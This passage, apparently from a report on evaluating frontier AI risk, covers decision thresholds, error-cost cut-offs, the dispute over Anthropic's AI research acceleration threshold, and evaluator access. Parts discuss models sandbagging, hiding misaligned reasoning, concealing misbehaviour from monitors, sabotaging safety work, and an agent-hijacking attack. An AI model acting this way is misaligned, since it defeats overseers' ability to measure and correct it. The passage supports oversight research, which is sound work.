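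An early-warning threshold is a lower level of ability that triggers a lighter response, usually more testing or a start on safeguards. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, set slightly below its critical levels, are an example. How far below the critical level to set the warning depends on how quickly the ability is growing and how long the safeguards take to build. If the invented model's success rate doubled every four months in training, and the safeguards took four months to build, the warning would have to be set at a success rate of 2.5% or lower.

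A model that crosses an early-warning threshold may still pose a low risk. If the risk is already high when the model crosses it, the threshold has failed to give early warning.

Buffers have the drawback of adding up without anyone noticing. A team might assume an unusually skilled attacker, then subtract a buffer from the threshold, then require near certainty that the model is below it. Nobody can say how cautious these three choices make the whole rule. The evaluators in the invented example leave their threshold at 5% and put all of their caution into a separate number, which is how sure they need to be that the model is below the threshold.

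### Two errors and what they cost

A finite test can only estimate a model's true success rate, so evaluators can make two kinds of error. They can miss a dangerous model by treating it as below the threshold when it is above, or raise a false alarm by restricting a model that is below the threshold.

In the example, the harm from a miss is mostly stolen data, and it falls on hospitals and other organisations that had no say in the release. A false alarm reduces the developer's sales and deprives programmers of a useful tool and security staff of a way to find weak points in their own systems. Some of these customers may go to a competitor with worse safeguards, so a false alarm can also reduce safety.

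Evaluators can miss a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one, and with a given test they can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If they restrict every model that completes even one intrusion, they will miss few dangerous models but restrict many harmless ones. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does.

Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, each measured against the cost of the right decision. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer releases the model, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If the developer restricts the model, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

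(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*.

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), and therefore

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The developer should treat the threshold as crossed when the probability that it has been crossed is above this cut-off. The cut-off depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put a price on a stolen patient record. The developer only has to say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. The cut-off is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

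### The cut-off in the invented example

Before testing, the evaluators and the developer agree that a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. This figure and the others in the example are invented. The cut-off is then 1/21, or about 4.8%. It is unrelated to the 5% in the claim. The 5% is a success rate on simulated networks, while the 4.8% is the highest probability the developer will accept that the model has reached that rate.

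Based on earlier models, they estimate a 20% prior probability (the probability before testing) that the model has crossed the threshold. They expect a false alarm for 13% of models that are below it. They have not decided which of two tests to pay for. The cheaper one catches 80% of models that have crossed the threshold, and the more thorough one catches 90%, mainly because of better elicitation.

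Suppose there are 1,000 models like this one, of which 200 have crossed the threshold and 800 have not. A clean result is one the evaluators agreed before testing to count as below the threshold.

| | Test that catches 80% | Test that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed, and the test flags them | 160 | 180 |
| Crossed, but the result is clean | 40 | 20 |
| Not crossed, but the test flags them | 104 | 104 |
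| Not crossed, and the result is clean | 696 | 696 |
| Probability of crossing after a clean result | 40 / 736 = 5.4% | 20 / 716 = 2.8% |
| Decision with a cut-off of 4.8% | Restrict | Release |

The cheaper test provides good evidence, since the probability that the model has crossed the threshold falls from 20% to 5.4% after a clean result. But 5.4% is still above the cut-off, and a flag would raise the probability to about 61%. The developer should therefore restrict the model whatever the result, which makes the test useless for this decision. The evaluators can work this out before they run any attempts. With these inputs, a test has to catch about 83% of crossed models before the developer can release the model after a clean result.

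Adding up the costs leads to the same conclusion. Restricting all 1,000 models without testing them would produce 800 false alarms, at a cost of 800*F*. Releasing every model that passes the cheaper test would produce 104 false alarms and 40 misses. Each miss costs 20*F*, so the total would be 904*F*, which is worse than restricting every model without testing. The better test would reduce the total to 504*F*.

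### How far anyone can know the inputs

Nobody knows these inputs very well. The developer can estimate the sales it would lose from a delay, but not what everyone else would lose. There is little history for estimating the harm from a miss, and almost none for the worst biological scenarios. Evaluators can base the prior probability on earlier models and related benchmarks, though a new model may have improved by more than its predecessors did. They can measure a detection rate only if they have models they already know to be dangerous, or a good substitute.

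The evaluators can check which errors in the inputs would change the decision. After a clean result on the better test, release remains the right choice if the prior is as high as about 30%, or if a miss is up to about 34 times as bad as a false alarm. The decision based on the cheaper test is much more sensitive to such errors. If the prior were 17% instead of 20%, a clean result would bring the probability down to 4.5%, and the model could be released.

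A developer disappointed by 5.4% could easily shift it by three percentage points by changing the inputs. Developers therefore need to write down the threshold and the inputs, or at least a range for each input, before the test. The calculation can also reveal a disagreement that more testing will not resolve. Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm has a cut-off of about 1%, and would want a test that catches nearly 97% of models that have crossed the threshold.

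Koessler and colleagues advise that risk thresholds should inform decisions about frontier AI without determining them, because risk estimates are so unreliable. The same seems right for the cut-off. A developer should have to explain any departure from the formula, but it may have a good reason for one. For example, the people exposed to the harm may not be the ones who benefit, and a simple sum of harms and benefits ignores that.

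### Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used a rule that avoids probabilities: treat a threshold as crossed if testing cannot rule it out. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards that included better protection against theft of the model and classifiers to block help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold requiring these safeguards. It concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

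One of the tests had numerical bounds for uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Anthropic had estimated from its threat modelling that an uplift of 5 times or more would bring significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with Opus 4 as well, and graders scored the plans. According to the system card, the average score was 25% without the model and 63% with it, an uplift of about 2.5 times.

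Opus 4's result was below the lower bound, so a strict reading of this one test would have cleared it. Anthropic judged the result too close to the bound to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and applied the safeguards. That was sensible, because the measurement was noisy. But the bound did not decide the outcome, and a company with the same discretion could have used it to justify weaker safeguards.

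OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biological capability under its Preparedness Framework while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (February 2026) explains that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. By 1 September, OpenAI had judged that Astra did reach Critical, so it no longer needed the precautionary wording.

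Astra is the best argument for the rule among these cases. If OpenAI had waited for a positive finding, the stricter controls would have come more than three weeks later, when the model already had the ability. The cut-off formula also supports the rule. When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, the cut-off is so low that "probably below the threshold" isn't good enough, and "we can't rule it out" fairly describes a probability above a few per cent. The rule also gives a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards a reason to commission more tests, which usually only the developer can do. Anthropic added in 2025 that using its defences early would let it improve them through experience.

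Some of the drawbacks come from false alarms, such as when a classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions. A less obvious problem is that "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. A test of ordinary size can't rule out a 1-in-10,000 chance, so the evaluators must have some probability in mind below which they would stop worrying. If they don't write it down before testing, they can choose it after seeing the result. Two companies could both follow the rule sincerely, one with a cut-off of 1% and the other with 20%.

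The rule can also weaken the incentive to measure. Once a company has applied the safeguards, it gains little commercially from learning whether the model had crossed the threshold, and outsiders may never find out. The rule is also practical only while companies can bear the response it requires. Adding a classifier is some burden, but halting development could make a company lose its place in the industry. The higher the threshold, the more tempted a company will be to conclude that it can rule out that its model has crossed it.

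A cautious designation also does not guarantee that the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The company first deployed models with its blocking classifiers in May 2025, but those classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. For those eleven months, the cautious decision about Opus 4 did not provide the intended protection. A decision rule that ends with "apply the safeguards" should include a check that they are running everywhere.

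### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how much a threshold's wording can leave open to interpretation, even when it contains a number. The dispute was about AI that speeds up AI research. If a company's models help it build better models, which then help even more, models could gain dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026, which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and this must be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans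 to be monitoring everything that happens within its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors).

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this rating, because it rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that research could accelerate before full automation.

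In the public version of its next Risk Report, published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

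The public sentence was true if 1.97 was right, but it left readers with the impression that Anthropic had some distance to go. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The blogger Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave only a lower bound, a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That would be true of a speed-up of 1.6 or of 3, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had reached the threshold of 2.

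METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the early-warning threshold.

The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is based on eleven weeks inside the company. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable outcome,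 whereas Anthropic's threshold is about capabilities overall.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

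The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Zvi. Adding models from every developer lowered it to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR explained the lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The policy refers to the "fastest sustained rate" without specifying an index or a baseline period, so it does not settle these choices.

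The speed of AI progress is also different from the productivity of researchers, though the two are easily confused. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree with him, uses Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that, if the code is of similar quality, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Neither figure shows that Anthropic has crossed a threshold for the speed of its models' progress.

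Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains how the speed of researchers' labour relates to the speed of overall progress. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Because researchers also need compute for their experiments, Cotra's simple model requires their labour to speed up by the *square* of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that labour must speed up by 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 by now, since the easier discoveries are made first. On the same assumptions, researchers who worked twice as fast would speed up overall progress by only about 20%. A company that writes "a factor of 2" should therefore specify whether it means researchers' labour or overall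 progress.

For the condition about causes, outsiders have to trust METR. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. It also redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material, but it wrote that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

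Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied the same day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. That is a serious argument for withholding the causes of the speed-up, but a weaker one for the August wording, because "roughly two" would have revealed nothing about how to achieve it.

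Cotra read METR's report and the policy together and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days later Anthropic partly agreed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows the change through the company's documents for its stock market listing. In an early version, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment filed on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, said this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

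Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The policy allows for both because it requires only that Anthropic *observe or expect* the doubling. But it isn't obvious when an expectation starts to count, and Anthropic could have announced the same one in August, when it privately thought it plausible that it had already passed a factor of two.

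A cut-off for the probability of crossing the threshold would have removed much of the room for argument about whether 1.97 was less than 2. On a rough reading of METR's confidence interval, there was around a 40% chance that the true ratio was 2 or more. If the policy had required Anthropic to act once crossing was more likely than not, the benchmark evidence alone would not have required action. It would have done so under the invented developer's cut-off of 4.8%, since 40% is well above that.

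## What access the evaluator needs

The evaluators of the invented coding model want to show that one checkpoint, with its tools on and its safeguards off, rarely completes an intrusion. Suppose the developer offers them an ordinary customer account. The model refuses most of their instructions, so they can't tell whether it could have broken in, and more attempts won't help. They have to get a version that doesn't refuse, or change the claim to one about the product with its safeguards on. Evaluators should therefore use the claim to work out what access they need, and ask for it before they agree to a schedule.

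### Matching access to claims

| Claim | Access it requires | Conclusion lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| The released model stays below a threshold | The final checkpoint | That the result applies to what customers get |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version that doesn't refuse, good tools and enough compute | That failure means inability |
| Nobody could add the ability by further training | Permission to fine-tune, or records of the developer's own attempts | That the model is safe in the hands of someone who can retrain it |
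| The model is not sandbagging | Its raw reasoning text | That a low score reflects a full effort |
| Training did not reward deception | Training data, reward records and intermediate checkpoints | That the cause of any deception lies elsewhere |
| Models have not misbehaved inside the company | Internal logs and monitoring records | Anything about behaviour outside the tests |
| The company follows its own safety procedures | Internal documents and private staff interviews | That practice matches the written policy |

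Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so evaluators may need an early checkpoint to get their tests working and the final one to test what will be released. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. Without the final checkpoint, evaluators end up with good evidence about a configuration that the developer did not launch, as AISI did with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

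Evaluators usually avoid refusals in tests of ability by using a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving cyber and biosecurity testers models with and without safety mitigations. Some organisations also received the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Testers read it for signs of sandbagging that the answer alone would not reveal.

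It is harder to give outside evaluators the ability to fine-tune a model, because fine-tuning takes equipment as well as permission. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI needed to know whether a malicious person could train it to reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the major AI companies could run that experiment. OpenAI ran it and spent several weeks showing outside assessors its methods and results. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls this kind of review confirmation and distinguishes it from assessments that apply independent methods. The reviewers could get a weak method improved, but they had to rely on OpenAI to run it as described.

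Knowing how a system works can also change what an evaluator finds. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system's architecture before it attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security holes and at first thought nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. A team with less time or less knowledge of the system might have reported the holes as harmless.

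Evaluators need time to read a lot of material if they are to check claims about what happened inside a company. After the Hugging Face breach, the outside investigators first had two days on site at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators themselves said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Access to the logs was therefore less useful than it sounds. For a full investigation of such an incident, METR would want to run the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. It estimates that this could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. Narrower questions take less time. METR lists two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which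 one or two outside researchers attacked the company's internal monitoring for three weeks and found new vulnerabilities.

### The access taxonomy and the EU Code of Practice

Companies tend to describe what they give evaluators in vague phrases such as "deep access". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more exact vocabulary that separates access to the model, information about the model, and time.

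With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests to the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, the scores from which the model chooses its next token. White-box access is full access, including the activations (the values inside the model as it processes a text), the gradients (which indicate how changes to its internal settings would alter the output) and the ability to fine-tune. A developer giving only black-box access can still offer a helpful-only model with its classifiers off instead of the product as sold. Testing the invented intrusion claim requires no more than that, provided the evaluators also get the tools and the compute.

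Deeper access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability. Evaluators can use log-probabilities to get less noisy measurements, and activations to attack a model more effectively than they could by sending requests alone. More time and information can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and find out whether the set-up caused it.

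In this taxonomy, information covers training data, deployment settings, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. Time ranges from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team can run its existing tests in that time, but it will struggle to build and debug a test for a new claim.

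The paper combines these aspects into three Access Levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or when the decision to deploy depends on the result. Taken literally, that last condition would require AL3 for any evaluation that could stop a release, but outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

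The levels also fit some claims badly because they were written for tests of dangerous capability. An evaluator testing whether models have misbehaved during internal use, for example, needs nearly all the company's records but has little use for gradients. This is a reason to negotiate each aspect of access separately.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the same three aspects. Companies that sign it commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it, and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't specify which methods of access each involves. Charnock and colleagues, in an unofficial reading, match them to AL1, AL2 and AL3 in that order, though they expect the standards to change. If they are right, a company could offer the lowest level and still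 comply. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, similarly requires "sufficient technical access" without listing what is sufficient. Evaluators who want more than the minimum will have to argue that the claim they are testing requires it.

### Developer assurances

Even with generous access, an evaluator has to take some things on trust. METR was unusually open about this in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the risk to be low, both for the model and for six months of further development if progress stayed on trend. It also published a table of the assumptions behind this judgement, with the statement OpenAI had offered for each. The first two columns below paraphrase that table, and the third adds what would follow if OpenAI's statement were false.

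| METR's assumption | OpenAI's statement | Effect of a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or otherwise mislead the evaluation | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Scores may understate ability, and innocent-looking reasoning is no longer good evidence |
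| The model's ability to sandbag or tamper is not a large jump over existing models | The abilities METR measured fit the trend in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think the reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR may have missed deliberate underperformance |
| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts the core results, and has shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically | The model may be far more capable than METR measured |
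| The model has no unexpectedly easy opportunity to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and keeps some human oversight of its security-critical functions | The model could do serious damage with less ability than METR thought necessary |
| The assumptions behind METR's upper limit for the next six months are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | Future models may exceed the limit |

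METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true. If one of them was false, METR's measurements would still accurately record what the model did in the tests. But METR could no longer infer from them that the model was unable to do much more, and the low-risk conclusion depends on that inference. The test data might not reveal that a statement was false. METR looked for sandbagging in the model's reasoning and found no evidence of it, but this is only reassuring if OpenAI had not trained the model to keep signs of sandbagging out of its reasoning.

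An assurance can be false without anyone lying. While Anthropic's classifiers were not running on its contractors' conversations, anyone at the company who told an evaluator that the classifiers covered every conversation would have been wrong. "We know of no contrary evidence" is an especially weak assurance because it depends on who answered and whom they asked. Evaluators should at least find out which employee is giving the assurance and how they would know.

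Evaluators can also ask for documents. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing materials are probably the hardest for a company to slant, because their writers were not answering an evaluator's question.

By June 2026 METR had more access at OpenAI, but it still couldn't check everything. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also shared internal incidents in which the model had cheated or concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch worse. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more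 worried, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to rule this out in a traditional pre-release evaluation, which doesn't include deep access to internal systems. The reassurance also depends on OpenAI having shared a fair selection of its incidents.

Better access reduces how much an evaluator has to take on trust. In a progress report, METR (2026) says the depth of access behind its Frontier Risk Report let it put a bound on risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects".

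### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Putting evaluators inside the company is meant to replace some of these assurances with evidence. The terms OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 differ a good deal among its four assessors.

Apollo Research, which is assessing the four claims about subversion, receives selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and the compute for its own tests. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, and sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to thezvi, it can't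 publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models to help debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

If OpenAI chooses the checkpoints and decides which training data are relevant, Apollo can conclude only that it found no reward for subversion in that selection. To extend the conclusion to all of OpenAI's training, Apollo would need assurance that the selection was representative.

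OpenAI also limits contact with its staff. It approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI's limits seriously weaken a claim about internal use, because an employee who knew of an unlogged incident could not discuss it with Apollo in confidence.

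Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics compared all this with a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another former OpenAI employee, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman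 had already promised far more. OpenAI had recently fired both men, which may bias their accounts, but they had first-hand knowledge of the arrangements.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not already approved. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it listed source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs.

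The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, since an employee can ask a colleague a question without permission. The access may still be enough for some claims, and METR may be able to study a single training run well without Slack. The larger gap is in which questions the assessments cover. As thezvi points out, none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and private interviews and everyday messages would matter most for that claim.

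### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in October 2026. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrowly defined categories. METR can challenge these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Apollo's six-person team has no such open invitation to talk to OpenAI's staff.

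Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Architecture could matter for some claims. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, assumed that the model had no architectural changes critical to risk. An evaluator who can't see the architecture has to rely on the developer for that information.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic was still developing its arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business.

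Access on this scale again gives evaluators too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents while they also design their own tests. His objection applies most strongly to a general verdict that the company is safe. Six people can probably answer a narrower question, as long as they choose it themselves.

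### Confidentiality, publication and payment

Publication terms are part of access, because an evaluator who can publish only what the developer likes isn't much use to the public, even if they see everything. Evaluators should settle these terms before work begins.

OpenAI's standard terms for evaluators in 2025 were restrictive as written. Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI published required them to get its written approval before publishing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and anything an evaluator discovered by using them. If an evaluator found something so serious that OpenAI never released the model, the public might not learn of it without OpenAI's consent.

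A company may make little use of such rights. OpenAI reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR understood the review to be about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions or tone in response. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. In the Hugging Face case, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report, although the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. Changes of emphasis can still matter to a decision-maker who reads only the summary.

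In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with control their own methods, conclusions and what they publish. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

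The companies have reasons for caution. They worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors, and they have discussed having employees observe evaluators, or barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues describe more technical risks. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and one who knows how the classifiers fail has information that attackers would want. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a real cyberattack. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

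Most of these risks call for security measures but are weak grounds for refusing access altogether. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of which files each evaluator opened, and on-site rooms for reading documents. METR (2026) sorts its own information into six levels of confidentiality and limits which of its staff know what. Some measures make the evaluation less informative, however. Having a company employee sit in on every conversation may keep secrets safer, but staff will be less candid.

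Redaction is harder to deal with because the same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. Readers can't see what was redacted, so they need the evaluator to tell them whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR could not have written this about its November report on research at Anthropic, because redactions removed most of that report's most informative evidence.

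Payment is the remaining threat to independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who own shares in the developer or receive funding from it. METR does its evaluations unpaid and had recently raised commitments of about $71 million. But under voluntary arrangements, a company that dislikes one of METR's reports can refuse to take part in the next.

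## Designing the test: tasks, comparisons and elicitation

Suppose the developer of the invented coding model gives its evaluators everything they asked for, including a variant that doesn't refuse requests. They could spend an afternoon comparing the model with its predecessor on hacking puzzles, or several months building office networks for it to break into. If the model does worse on the puzzles than a predecessor that has caused no trouble, that comparison may be enough. If it does much better, the evaluators still need the office networks to find out whether it would complete 2% or 20% of intrusions.

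### Five designs

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) divides tests of dangerous capability into three kinds. Relative assessments compare a new model with one that evaluators have already examined. Bottleneck assessments test a skill that experts believe attackers need and mostly lack. Threat simulations take the model through large parts of an attack from beginning to end. The Forum treats expert red-teaming and controlled trials as methods within these kinds, but their costs and uses differ enough to justify listing them separately.

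| Design | Typical cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a released model | Days, mostly automated | The new model is probably no more capable than one whose risk people have already accepted |
| Test of one bottleneck skill | A few days to two weeks | Experts agree on a step that attackers can't do without |
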